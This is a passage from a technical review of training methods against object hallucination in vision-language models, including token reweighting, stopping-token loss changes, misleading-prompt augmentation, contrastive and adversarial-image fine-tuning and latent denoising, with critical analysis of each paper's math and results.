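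Lee and Hwang do not report recall or caption length alongside these rates. Several of their sample answers are shorter after selective training, and shorter answers could account for part of the improvement. Their test with misleading text is better evidence that the model relied less on language. When they paired questions about images with false descriptions, selective training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 32.1 to 42.3 per cent, while its accuracy without the false descriptions hardly changed.

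### Favouring words that the image makes less likely

Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, recommend nearly the opposite. They define the visual dependence of a token as

$$d(y_t) = \frac{p(y_t \mid v) - p(y_t \mid v^*)}{\max\left[p(y_t \mid v),\, p(y_t \mid v^*)\right]},$$

where $v$ is the image and $v^*$ is a copy with so much noise that little of the picture remains. Both probabilities also depend on the preceding text. The score runs from −1 to 1. If the correct word has a probability of 0.6 with the clean image and 0.15 with the noisy one, its score is 0.75. Shen and colleagues call tokens with a score of at least 0.25 image-positive, tokens below −0.25 image-negative, and the rest image-invariant.

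They used these groups to study LLaVA's descriptions of 500 COCO photographs. Most of the words for objects, real or hallucinated, were image-invariant tokens, and about 95 per cent of the hallucinations came within three tokens of an image-invariant one. The 95 per cent figure is weak evidence, because most tokens are image-invariant and almost any word would have one nearby.

To turn the scores into weights, they set $w_t = -d(y_t)$ for tokens with a negative score and $w_t = 0$ for all others. An alternative version keeps the positive scores and sets the negative ones to zero. A softmax then gives the weight of each of the $T$ tokens in the answer:

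$$m_t = T\,\frac{e^{\tau w_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} e^{\tau w_s}}.$$

The weights average 1, so the method redistributes the loss without making it larger overall. Raising the temperature $\tau$ makes the weights more uneven, the reverse of the usual convention. The main experiments use $\tau = 0.5$.

Suppose an answer has three tokens, with $w$ equal to 0.8, 0 and 0. The exponentials are $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.49. The image-negative token gets a weight of $3 \times 1.49 / 3.49 \approx 1.28$, and the other two get 0.86 each. In a more realistic answer, where five tokens out of 100 have $w = 0.8$, those five get a weight of about 1.46 each and the other 95 get about 0.98. Apart from a special rule for the token that ends the answer, no token can count more than $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as much as another in the same answer.

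That token's weight never falls below 1, because lowering it too far affected the length of the model's answers. The researchers also used the ordinary loss for the first half of training, so the model could learn to judge visual dependence before the weights took effect. This warm-up made little difference to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which hallucinated in 51.2 per cent of captions with it and 51.4 per cent without. The extra passes with noisy images added about 20 per cent to training time.

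It is not clear why this should reduce hallucination. An image-negative word is a word in the training answer that the model gives a lower probability when the image is included. Sometimes the image lowers the probability of a correct word, and extra weight on that word would help. But the training answer may be wrong. If a caption mentions a car that is not in the picture, "car" would also be an image-negative word, and the method would train harder on the error.

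Shen and colleagues instead argue that the method helps because image-negative words are mostly not objects, so it reduces the weight of the object words where hallucinations occur. This effect can only be small, since words that are not image-negative lose only about 2 per cent of their weight in the 100-token example.

Each cell below gives the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object, then recall, then average caption length. The paper does not state the unit of length, but sample captions suggest it is words.

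| Model and training data | Ordinary loss | Image-negative emphasis | Image-positive emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-Detail | 54.2 / 78.3 / 102.1 | 51.2 / 78.4 / 101.8 | 56.8 / 78.6 / 102.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-Instruct | 57.0 / 78.7 / 105.3 | 48.8 / 77.6 / 99.8 | 52.2 / 79.3 / 99.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, LLaVA-Detail | 54.6 / 77.3 / 105.2 | 51.0 / 76.6 / 105.4 | 52.4 / 77.8 / 105.1 |
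| PaliGemma-3B, LLaVA-Detail | 51.0 / 76.3 / 100.7 | 47.8 / 74.4 / 101.0 | 52.8 / 79.1 / 100.5 |
| Bunny-8B, SVIT-Detail | 44.4 / 74.4 / 350.1 | 40.4 / 73.5 / 353.4 | 44.0 / 75.9 / 343.8 |

Emphasising image-negative tokens lowered the hallucination rate in all five settings, mostly without shortening the captions. Recall fell in four of the settings. FaithScore, which uses other models to check individual facts in a caption against the image, improved in only two.

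The largest gain, a fall in the hallucination rate from 57.0 to 48.8 per cent on LLaVA-Instruct, is also the hardest to trust. In a separate experiment on the same data, the researchers removed examples at random and trained with the ordinary loss. Removing 10 per cent of the examples lowered the rate to 52.8 per cent, and removing 20 per cent lowered it to 50.4. Random removal should not help this much, so the 57.0 per cent may have come from an unlucky run. Every result comes from a single run with the same random seed. Reweighting improves on the 50.4 per cent by less than two points, a difference that sampling error in CHAIR could easily produce.

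The paper also claims that emphasising image-positive tokens increases both recall and hallucination. Recall rose in all five settings, but hallucination did not rise consistently. The share of captions with a hallucination rose in two settings and fell in three, though one of those falls was only 0.4 points. The per-object rate rose in three and fell in two. In every setting, emphasising image-positive tokens gave higher recall and more captions with a hallucination than emphasising image-negative ones. This looks like a choice between fuller and more cautious descriptions.

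If the weighting itself causes the improvement, a stronger version should have a larger effect. With PaliGemma, raising $\tau$ from 0.25 to 1.5 steadily lowered the hallucination rate from 49.8 to 44.4 per cent, while recall fell from 76.4 to 74.0. But with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate stayed between 51.2 and 52.2 per cent. The method also helped when fully trained LLaVA models were trained for one more epoch. The 7B model reached 42.4 per cent, compared with 48.8 with the ordinary loss, and the 13B model reached 42.4, compared with 48.2. PaliGemma barely improved in the same test.

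These results are hard to reconcile with those of Lee and Hwang. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, their cut-off for a token's gain was −0.021, so words such as "of" stayed in the loss, while words that the image made less likely were excluded. Shen and colleagues emphasise those excluded words, yet both papers report less hallucination. The results do not strictly contradict each other, because the experiments differ in training data, in how much of the model they update and in whether they discard examples. But they undermine any simple rule about which words deserve more weight. A fair test would train both versions on the same data with several random seeds and compare captions of similar length.

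Neither approach helps much with yes/no questions. Shen and colleagues trained LLaVA on a mixture with many short answers, and its POPE accuracy rose only from 85.4 to 85.9 per cent. They suggest that an answer of a few tokens leaves little loss to redistribute.

### Letting the model stop

An earlier method changes the loss for only the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which a language model produces to end its answer. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) argued that very detailed training captions teach models to continue after they have described everything they can perceive.

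Suppose a model has covered the main objects in a picture and puts a probability of 0.6 on EOS, but the training caption continues with "In the background". Under the ordinary loss, the gradient on the EOS logit is $0.6 - 0 = 0.6$, so training makes the model less likely to stop there. Yue and colleagues leave EOS out of the softmax wherever the training caption continues:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j \neq \text{EOS}} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{\text{EOS}}} = 0.$$

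The ordinary loss still applies at the caption's true end, where it raises the EOS logit, so the model still learns to stop. But training no longer directly penalises the model for assigning probability to EOS earlier in the caption.

They also tested whether the image affects when the model stops writing. Adding noise to the image made LLaVA-1.5 more likely to end its answer at a given point, while adding a second image or hiding some of the earlier text made it less likely. This suggests that the model compares its text with the image rather than only imitating the usual length of a caption.

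After LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained further on LLaVA-Instruct, the share of its captions containing a hallucination fell from 50.0 to 36.8 per cent. Average caption length fell from 100.6 to 76.2, and recall fell from 77.1 to 74.3. The new model left out 263 hallucinated objects and 104 real ones that the original had mentioned. Cutting the original captions short, or making the model favour EOS when it answers, gave a worse trade-off between hallucination and recall. The method made no difference on POPE, where answers are too short for stopping to matter.

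The loss of detail can be much greater when the method is used in a model's first round of instruction tuning. In the LLaVA-Instruct comparison by Shen and colleagues, it reduced the hallucination rate from 57.0 per cent under the ordinary loss to 24.4 per cent, but captions shrank from about 105 words to about 57 and recall fell from 78.7 to 66.9. PaliGemma's captions shrank from 101 words to 42, and its recall fell from 76.3 to 56.1. Bunny lost little detail, with captions going from 350 words to 312 and recall unchanged. Its hallucination rate fell from 44.4 to 40.8 per cent, almost as low as with image-negative emphasis.

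Yue and colleagues softened the trade-off between hallucination and recall by mixing their loss equally with the ordinary one. When they trained an older LLaVA from scratch, their loss alone lowered the hallucination rate from 35.4 to 24.2 per cent, but also lowered recall from 64.8 to 55.9. The equal mixture gave a hallucination rate of 26.6 per cent and a recall of 57.5. The lower recall may be acceptable for short summaries of a picture. For full descriptions, a developer would need to check that the model had not stopped before the difficult parts.

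### Putting misleading text before the question

*PerturboLLaVA* (2025) leaves the loss on the answer unchanged and makes the answer harder to predict from text. Suppose a picture shows a green banana and the question is about its colour. The training prompt begins with a passage explaining that bananas turn yellow as they ripen, which is true but suggests the wrong answer. The loss excludes this passage, and the model must still answer "green".

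The effect on the gradient follows from $p_i - y_i$. In an invented example, the model normally gives "green" a probability of 0.9, so the gradient on that logit is −0.1. If the passage lowers the probability to 0.3, the gradient becomes −0.7, seven times as large. The passage therefore makes an example useful again after the model has nearly finished learning from it.

The researchers applied this to 160,000 question-answering examples in LLaVA-1.5's existing training data. Given each image, question and answer, GPT-4o wrote a passage that agreed with general knowledge but pointed away from the answer. The researchers used a second round of prompting to check and supplement the text. In the main version, they added a sentence before the passage to warn the model that the text was misleading, and a sentence after it to tell the model to use the image. They varied the wording of these hints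 so that the model would not learn a fixed pattern.

The paper justifies the method with a probability argument. It divides the text before the next word $x_k$ into a part that expresses the language prior, $x^p$, and the remainder, $x^{-p}$. Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(x_k \mid x^p, x^{-p}, I) \propto p(x_k \mid x^{-p}, I)\; p(x^p \mid x_k, x^{-p}, I).$$

The next step assumes that, once the next word and the image are known, the two parts of the text are independent. This removes $x^{-p}$ from the last factor. A second use of Bayes' theorem then gives

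$$p(x_k \mid x^p, x^{-p}, I) \propto p(x_k \mid x^{-p}, I)\;\frac{p(x_k \mid x^p, I)}{p(x_k)}.$$

The first factor is what the model would predict without the language prior. The paper treats the numerator of the fraction as a fixed property of the language model and ignores the denominator, which it assumes is roughly uniform. Training can then improve the prediction only through the first factor, which depends on the image.

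Several of these steps are doubtful. The independence assumption fails because GPT-4o wrote each misleading passage to suit the question that follows it. The denominator should be $p(x_k \mid I)$, which cannot be ignored as a constant because the likely words vary from image to image. The language model is not fixed either, since the researchers updated it together with the projector. The argument is best read as an intuition about what the method might encourage.

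The paper's appendix offers another argument, this time about gradients. It compares the vision-language model $\pi$ with the original language model $\mu$, and defines $r = \log(\pi/\mu)$ as the extra support that $\pi$ gives to a word. Let $x^+$ be the misleading passage, and let $r^+$ be the value of $r$ when both models read it. Leaving out the earlier words, the definitions imply

$$\log\frac{\pi(x_t \mid x^+, I)}{\pi(x_t \mid I)} = r^+ - r + \log\frac{\mu(x_t \mid x^+)}{\mu(x_t)}.$$

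Suppose the passage cuts the language model's probability of "green" from 0.2 to 0.05. The last term is then $-\log 4$, or about −1.39. To keep its own probability of "green" unchanged, the vision-language model must raise $r$ by 1.39. According to the appendix, the passage should change the language model's prediction as much as possible, because a larger change gives a stronger training signal.

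The equation is correct, but it contains no gradient and cannot show that the model learns to make more use of the image. A model that ignored the passage would also keep its probability of "green" unchanged, and its $r$ would rise by the same 1.39. The hints make ignoring the passage easy to learn, because they tell the model to disregard it.

The experiments are more persuasive than either argument. All the methods below start from LLaVA-1.5-7B. VCD and OPERA are applied only when the model generates an answer, and RLAIF-V is preference training that uses feedback from a larger model.

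| Method | Captions with a hallucinated object (%) | Hallucinated share of objects (%) | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 54.2 | 15.0 | 46.9 |
| VCD | 51.2 | 14.3 | 46.9 |
| OPERA | 50.8 | 14.2 | 47.1 |
| PerturboLLaVA | 36.1 | 10.4 | 47.5 |
| PerturboLLaVA with OPERA | 33.1 | 10.1 | 47.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 18.1 | 4.7 | 51.3 |

On CHAIR, PerturboLLaVA clearly beats the answer-time methods, but RLAIF-V hallucinates far less than PerturboLLaVA. However, RLAIF-V lowered LLaVA's score on MMBench, a broad test of visual understanding, from 67.3 to 63.7, while PerturboLLaVA raised it to 68.9. PerturboLLaVA's advantage over the answer-time methods nearly disappears on HalFscore, the PerturboLLaVA paper's own measure of a caption's accuracy and completeness. It scores 52.2, and VCD scores 52.0.

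To find out whether the content of the passages mattered, the researchers replaced them with unrelated text. They also tried leaving out the hints.

| Training prompt | Captions with a hallucinated object (%) | Caption length | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 54.2 | 100 | 67.3 |
| Unrelated text, with hints | 52.4 | 99 | 67.4 |
| Misleading text, with a warning and a reminder | 36.1 | 89 | 68.9 |
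| Misleading text, with a reminder only | 33.6 | 82 | 67.8 |
| Misleading text, no hints | 32.3 | 78 | 66.5 |

Unrelated text had little effect on CHAIR, so the improvement came from the misleading content rather than from a longer prompt or an instruction to ignore something. Removing the hints reduced hallucination further, but it also shortened the captions and eventually lowered the MMBench score. Captions were also 11 per cent shorter in the main result, which probably explains part of the improvement but is unlikely to explain most of it. The method of Yue and colleagues had to shorten captions by 24 per cent to reach a similar hallucination rate, though it started from a slightly different baseline and chose words in a different way.

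Adding the passages increased training time by 6.4 per cent and memory use by 2.6 per cent, not counting the use of GPT-4o to write them. *PerturboLLaVA* reports no tests with misleading prompts that carry no warning and differ in style from GPT-4o's, so a developer who wants to use the method should run some. If accuracy improved only on passages like those in the training data, the model would have learned to recognise the passages rather than to check the image.

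## Loss terms on internal image and text representations

Reweighting words and altering prompts change how much a model learns from each word, but the loss still applies only to words. Another group of methods adds a loss term on the vectors inside the model, including those that represent the image. (Some reinforcement learning methods put a term on attention instead.)

The next-token loss sends a gradient to an image vector $h$ inside the language model only through errors on words, so the gradient is small once the words are easy to predict. If a caption never mentions a fork in the image, the loss also does not directly train the model to keep the fork distinct from the tablecloth. Adding a term $\lambda R(h)$ to the loss gives $h$ an extra gradient, $\lambda\,\partial R/\partial h$, which does not depend on word errors. Choosing a target for $h$ is difficult because a vector can match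 its target and still lead to a false answer.

In *Predictive Regularization Against Visual Representation Degradation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how image vectors change when only text supervises them. They averaged the image vectors at each layer of four models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, and trained linear classifiers on the averages to recognise bird species and other categories. The classifiers did worse on vectors from the middle layers than on those entering the language model. The vectors for patches from different objects also became more alike. In a model the team trained, accuracy on questions about images rose during pre-training while the classifier's accuracy fell.

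A linear classifier can only find information in a simple form, so the detail may survive in a form it cannot detect. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* used classifiers to show that information about object presence survives deep in some models. The loss of detail that Wang and colleagues found may matter more for fine distinctions, such as those between bird species.

### The contrastive loss

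A contrastive loss pulls chosen pairs of vectors together and pushes other pairs apart. The common form, InfoNCE, compares one vector with a matching vector (the positive) and with several that do not match (the negatives):

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

Here $s_+$ is the cosine similarity to the positive, $s_j$ is the similarity to negative $j$, and $\tau$ is a temperature. This is the next-token loss with similarities in place of logits, so the gradient has the same form, $(q_j - y_j)/\tau$, where $q_j$ is the softmax share of candidate $j$ and $y_j$ is 1 for the positive and 0 for the negatives.

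Suppose the image shows broccoli on a plate, and $\tau = 0.1$. (The similarities are invented.)

| Caption | Similarity | Share $q$ | Gradient on the similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli on a plate (positive) | 0.6 | 0.728 | −2.7 |
| Broccoli on a plate beside a fork | 0.5 | 0.268 | +2.7 |
| A dog catching a frisbee | 0.1 | 0.005 | +0.05 |

The loss is 0.32. Training raises the similarity to the true caption and lowers the similarity to the caption with the fork, while the dog has almost no effect. Without the fork caption the loss would be 0.007, and the model would have almost nothing left to learn from this image. Negatives that closely resemble the positive, called hard negatives, therefore provide most of the training signal. (Some researchers apply the same loss to gradients instead of hidden vectors.)

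Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to hallucination in *Hallucination Augmented Contrastive Learning for Multimodal Large Language Model*, with a method called HACL. They had GPT-4 write hallucinated captions and used them as hard negatives for the image. In their plots of the language model's last-token vectors before this training, images lay apart from text, and true captions were mixed with hallucinated ones. HACL reduced both problems. On MMHal-Bench it improved on MiniGPT-4 by 34.66 per cent and on LLaVA by 29.5 per cent. The survey *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) places HACL in the alignment phase, before instruction tuning.

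### Hallucinated negatives for video

GPT-4's false captions may not contain the mistakes that a particular model tends to make. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes the negatives from the video model itself. Its method, SANTA, uses a frozen copy of the model to caption each training video, but bans the words for objects and actions in the correct caption, along with their synonyms and broader terms. If the video shows someone mopping, the model outputs its next most likely word instead, perhaps "sweeping". The replacement word could describe something real that the caption left out, but this is less likely because the training captions average 318 words.

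SANTA adds three contrastive losses to the ordinary next-token loss. The first applies to whole videos and captions. The second matches each object's track through the frames with the phrase for that object. For the third, SANTA combines the tracks of interacting objects into a vector for the action and matches it with the verb phrase. The weights are 0.5 on the video loss and 0.25 on the object and action losses.

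The experiments on LLaVA-Video include ordinary fine-tuning on the same captions, so the effect of the contrastive terms can be separated from the effect of training on those captions. The first two columns below give HalFscore, the measure from *PerturboLLaVA*, for general captions. The last column gives accuracy on VidHal, a set of multiple-choice questions.

| Training | Object F1 | Action F1 | VidHal |
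|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 27.5 | 83.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.8 | 27.1 | 51.0 |
| HACL | 38.4 | 32.2 | 82.1 |
| SANTA | 39.7 | 34.0 | 86.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for more than half of SANTA's gain on objects and none of its gain on actions. It also made the model much worse at answering multiple-choice questions, which the contrastive methods did not do.

In the ablation, adding the self-generated negatives raised object F1 only from 37.0 to 37.9 and action F1 from 29.9 to 30.0, averaged over three kinds of caption. The object term raised the two scores more, by 1.9 and 3.4 points. Results on Qwen2.5-VL were mixed. For general captions, action F1 rose from 34.7 to 36.7 but object F1 fell from 44.3 to 42.1, although a version of F1 that recognises synonyms rose for both objects and actions.

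### INFUSE: averaging over masked views

Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* that small changes to an image can greatly change the model's internal vectors for it. The more they perturbed LLaVA-1.6's input images, the more the vectors varied and the more the model hallucinated. These effects could both come from the perturbed images giving the model less visual information. They test the link with INFUSE, a method that trains the vectors to be more stable.

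The training set has 2,000 images, each with a human-corrected answer and a rejected answer that contains hallucinations. The image encoder stays frozen. Training updates the projector and small adapters in the language model's last four layers.

In the first stage, INFUSE makes $K = 100$ copies of each image and masks a random 97 per cent of the patches in each. LLaVA-1.5's encoder divides an image into 576 patches, so each copy shows about 17 of them. The encoder and projector turn copy $k$ into an embedding $z_k$, and the average is the anchor:

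$$\bar z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k.$$

The loss treats the anchor as a constant. It pulls the embedding of the unmasked image, $z$, towards the anchor and pushes it away from $z_{\text{prev}}$, the embedding of the same image one training step earlier:

$$L_{V \to V} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(z,\bar z)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(z,\bar z)/\tau} + e^{\cos(z,z_{\text{prev}})/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.07.$$

Sarker and colleagues include the second vector to keep the projector changing and to prevent collapse, in which the projector produces nearly the same output for every image. It can do little of either because the gradient pushing $z$ away from $z_{\text{prev}}$ is very weak. Cosine similarity has a gradient of zero where two vectors coincide, and one small training step barely separates these two. A fully collapsed projector would have a loss of $\log 2$, about as low as the loss can go when steps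 are small. The trained models still describe a normal range of objects, so collapse does not seem to have happened.

The text term also belongs to the first stage. The model writes its own answer, and the final hidden state of that answer is its embedding $g$. With $t$ for the corrected answer and $\tilde t_j$ for the rejected answers in the batch,

$$L_{T \to T} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(g,t)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(g,t)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\cos(g,\tilde t_j)/\tau}}.$$

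This moves the internal representation of the answer towards that of the corrected text. It does not directly lower the probability of a false word, because the generated words stay fixed while the gradient passes through their hidden states.

The second stage aligns images with text. In each batch of 16, a contrastive loss pulls each image's final hidden state towards that of its corrected answer and away from those of the other answers. A second loss does the same from text to image. This stage also brings back the ordinary next-token loss on the corrected answers.

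#### What averaging guarantees

Averaging more views gives a more precise anchor. Let $\mu$ be the mean embedding over all possible masked views, and let $e_k = z_k - \mu$ be the deviation of view $k$. The anchor's expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar z - \mu\|^2 = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k].$$

The views are independent and each deviation averages zero, so every term with $j \neq k$ vanishes. That leaves $K$ terms of the form $\mathbb{E}\|e_k\|^2$. If the variance is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction of a $d$-dimensional space, each of these is at most $d\sigma^2$, and therefore

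$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar z - \mu\|^2 \le \frac{K\,d\sigma^2}{K^2} = \frac{d\sigma^2}{K}.$$

The root-mean-square error is at most $\sigma\sqrt{d/K}$, where $K$ is the number of views. With $d = 4096$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, a value chosen for illustration, the bound is 6.4 for one view and 0.64 for 100 views.

The result concerns how well the anchor estimates $\mu$, but $\mu$ may be a poor target. The proof describes the views as preserving the meaning of the image, which is doubtful when 97 per cent of the image is masked. If a fork covers ten patches, only about a quarter of the views show any of it. Even so, more views helped in practice. LLaVA-1.6's CHAIR score on AMBER fell from 4.2 with 10 views to 3.1 with 100, then rose to 3.2 with 200.

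A second bound connects embeddings to answers. It assumes that the language model is Lipschitz, meaning that its output distribution can change by at most $L$ times the distance its input embedding moves. For any set $\mathcal{H}$ of hallucinated answers,

$$\left|\Pr(\mathcal{H} \mid z) - \Pr(\mathcal{H} \mid \mu)\right| \le L\,\|z - \mu\|.$$

Suppose the right-hand side is 0.05. If the model invents a fork with probability 0.02 at $\mu$, it does so with probability at most 0.07 at $z$. But if the probability at $\mu$ is 0.90, it is at least 0.85 at $z$, so the model usually invents the fork in both cases. As Sarker and colleagues acknowledge, the bound limits how much the answer changes, whether or not the answer is correct. They give no estimate of $L$, and the bound is uninformative if the right-hand side exceeds 1.

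#### Results and ablations

Each cell gives AMBER's CHAIR, Cover and Hal scores. Lower is better for the first and third.

| Model | Original | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8 / 51.0 / 36.4 | 7.3 / 52.3 / 32.5 | 4.2 / 61.1 / 28.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 8.3 / 61.0 / 48.6 | 6.8 / 60.2 / 35.4 | 3.1 / 68.1 / 24.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.9 / 62.3 / 26.5 | 4.8 / 62.7 / 20.1 | 2.9 / 67.4 / 13.0 |

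On AMBER, the models mentioned fewer nonexistent objects and more real ones. LLaVA-1.6's answers shortened only from 131 to 125 tokens, so caution or brevity cannot explain its improvement. On Object HalBench, a separate test of image descriptions, however, the same model's recall of real objects fell from 55.0 to 51.1 per cent.

The image and text terms of the first stage each reduced hallucination, and combining them reduced it further. The first stage produced about half of the total fall in Hal, but only 14 to 37 per cent of the fall in CHAIR. Most of the CHAIR gain therefore came with the second stage, which also fine-tunes the model on human-corrected answers. The ablations do not include the second stage alone or plain fine-tuning on those 2,000 answers. This omission is important because Chang and colleagues found that, for video, plain fine-tuning accounted for much of the gain on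 objects.

Sarker and colleagues reran the three original models and retrained LLaVA-1.6 on the same data with DPO and with CHiP, another preference-training method. INFUSE beat DPO on 10 of 11 measures and CHiP on 9. CHiP's CHAIR score was 3.9, fairly close to INFUSE's 3.1, but its Cover was much lower, at 55.4 against 68.1. The figures for two other training methods (RLHF-V and HALVA) and for the answer-time methods on POPE come from earlier papers with different data. The baselines do not include HACL, the closest predecessor.

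One score got worse than with the original models. On HallusionBench, the share of images for which LLaVA-1.5 answered every question correctly (fAcc) fell from 24.9 to 23.1 per cent. Another result on the same benchmark looks odd. The share of questions answered correctly for every image version (qAcc) rose from 10.6 to 39.1 per cent, while overall accuracy rose only from 46.9 to 49.7. If all questions had the same number of image versions, the new model would be right about 17 per cent of the time on the remaining questions, far worse than guessing. The MMHal-Bench results also need checking, because INFUSE's overall rating with LLaVA-1.5 is 3.78 but its ratings for the eight question types average 3.10.

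The trained model is still not very stable. Masking 30 per cent of the patches at test time lowered LLaVA-1.5's Cover from 61.1 to 49.2. Random noise raised its Hal from 28.2 to 39.0, above the original model's 36.4 on clean images.

### Adversarial images as negatives

INFUSE leaves the image encoder unchanged. *Beyond Language Priors* attributes more of the problem to the encoder, arguing that some hallucinations begin with faulty visual features, especially when the answer is short and there is little text to mislead the model.

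The evidence includes a comparison between 500 images on which LLaVA-1.5 answered all ten questions about objects correctly and 500 on which it made at least one error. The average similarity between the embeddings of an image and its correct caption was 0.158 in the first group and −0.122 in the second. This is consistent with a visual fault, but the difference could also arise if crowded images are harder both to answer questions about and to match with a short caption.

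The researchers also used Smooth Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map from the gradient of the output with respect to the model's visual features. When the model missed an object, the map was more spread out than in correct cases, with 5.1 per cent higher entropy. When it invented an object, the map was more concentrated, with 6.2 per cent lower entropy. The formula adds all the output logits together instead of using only the answer's logit, so the map may partly show regions that have little to do with the answer.

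Changing the image signal gives stronger evidence. Adding noise to the images lowered average POPE accuracy from 84.2 to 73.9 per cent, and shrinking them lowered it to 75.1. These two results do not identify the cause of ordinary errors, because any model that uses its images should do worse when they are damaged. The stronger encoder described earlier is better evidence because it removed about one error in seven. This counts against the view that language alone causes the errors, but language priors could still cause many of the rest.

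The proposed remedy starts by making images that cause mistakes. Given an image $X$ that the model answers correctly, a procedure called AHAF changes the pixels to make a chosen wrong answer $y$ more likely:

$$X^{n+1} = \Pi\left(X^{n} - \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_X\left[-\log p(y \mid X^{n})\right]\right)\right).$$

The gradient here is with respect to the pixels, and the model's parameters stay fixed. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\alpha$, but its stated aim requires a minus.) After each step, $\Pi$ limits the total change in each colour value to 16 on the 0–255 scale. The procedure takes 100 steps and about 15 seconds per image.

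The researchers take the success of such small changes as a sign that the model's visual features lie close to the boundary between right and wrong answers. But similar attacks also fool accurate image classifiers, so their success does not show that the same weakness causes mistakes on ordinary photographs.

The second part, adversarial contrastive fine-tuning (ACFT), uses the original image as the positive and the altered one as the negative. With $t$ for the text embedding and $z^+$ and $z^-$ for the two images,

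$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{gen}} - 0.25\,\log \frac{e^{\cos(t,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(t,z^+)/\tau} + e^{\cos(t,z^-)/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.05.$$

$L_{\text{gen}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss. ACFT uses the pixel gradients only to produce training data, not in this loss, so it avoids the extra computation of differentiating a gradient. It updates the encoder, the projector and the language model.

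All the training methods below use LLaVA-1.5-7B and 6,000 COCO images:

| Training | Average POPE accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.1 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.8 |
| DPO | 84.9 |
| CHiP | 85.6 |
| ACFT with hallucinated captions as negatives | 84.9 |
| ACFT with adversarial images as negatives | 88.1 |

In POPE's adversarial setting, accuracy rose from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent. The precision and recall figures imply that the model said an absent object was present about 22 per cent of the time, down from 35, while its recognition of present objects barely changed. The model therefore got better at distinguishing present from absent objects rather than just becoming more likely to answer "no" to all questions.

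The comparison with hallucinated captions suggests that the altered images matter, but it does not prove that the original errors were visual, because altered images may make better training examples for short questions about images. Another control, which used unrelated photographs as negatives, is hard to interpret. It scored 48.3 per cent in the adversarial setting, below chance, so something probably went wrong in training.

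ACFT helped much less with longer descriptions. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 50.8 to 49.4 per cent, and AMBER's Hal score fell from 48.8 to 48.3. AMBER's CHAIR score fell more, from 11.2 to 8.9. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to language priors having more influence on long answers.

### Preserving visual detail inside the language model

Two other methods give the image vectors a target inside the language model and do not use hallucinated examples at all. Wang and colleagues responded to the loss of detail in the middle layers with predictive regularisation. A small network $f$ must predict the image vector that entered the language model, $h_i^0$, from the vector at the same position in the middle layer, $h_i^m$. Averaged over $N$ patches, the extra loss is

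$$L_{\text{PRe}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\left(f(h_i^m),\, h_i^0\right).$$

The target counts as a constant, so the term cannot succeed by changing the target to suit the prediction.

Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, make the prediction harder. During training they add noise to about 10 per cent of the image vectors entering the language model and replace another 2 per cent with a mask. Important patches tend to get noise rather than a mask, which leaves some of their content intact. A small decoder must then recover the clean features at the damaged positions from a middle layer.

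Their loss has three parts. One reduces the distance between each recovered vector $\hat y_i$ and its clean target $y_i$. Another uses a KL divergence to keep the pattern of similarities between patches close to the original pattern. The third is a contrastive loss whose negatives are the other damaged patches in the same image:

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\log\frac{e^{\cos(\hat y_i,y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j \in C} e^{\cos(\hat y_i,y_j)/\tau}},$$

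where $C$ is the set of damaged positions. If both a fork patch and a tablecloth patch are damaged, the model has to recover them as different things.

| | Predictive regularisation | Latent denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Image vectors entering the language model | Clean encoder features (after patch merging in Qwen2.5-VL) |
| Layer with the extra loss | Middle; 16 of 32 in LLaVA's language model | Middle; 16 of 32 in LLaVA's language model |
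| Loss | Cosine similarity | Reconstruction, similarity pattern and contrastive |
| Hallucination tests | POPE | POPE and HallusionBench |
| Hallucination in descriptions | Not measured | Not measured |

Both methods discard their extra networks after training, so neither slows the model's answers. The choice of layer matters for both methods. When Wang and colleagues moved their loss to the last layer, some scores fell below the original model's. Image vectors at that layer mostly resemble common, uninformative tokens, perhaps because the language model has already finished using the vectors.

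Both targets preserve any mistakes the encoder has made, a risk that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried features from DINOv2, a separate vision model, as the target. On MMVP, a test of visual details that CLIP tends to miss, this raised one model's score from 20.0 to 28.7 but lowered another's from 46.0 to 45.3.

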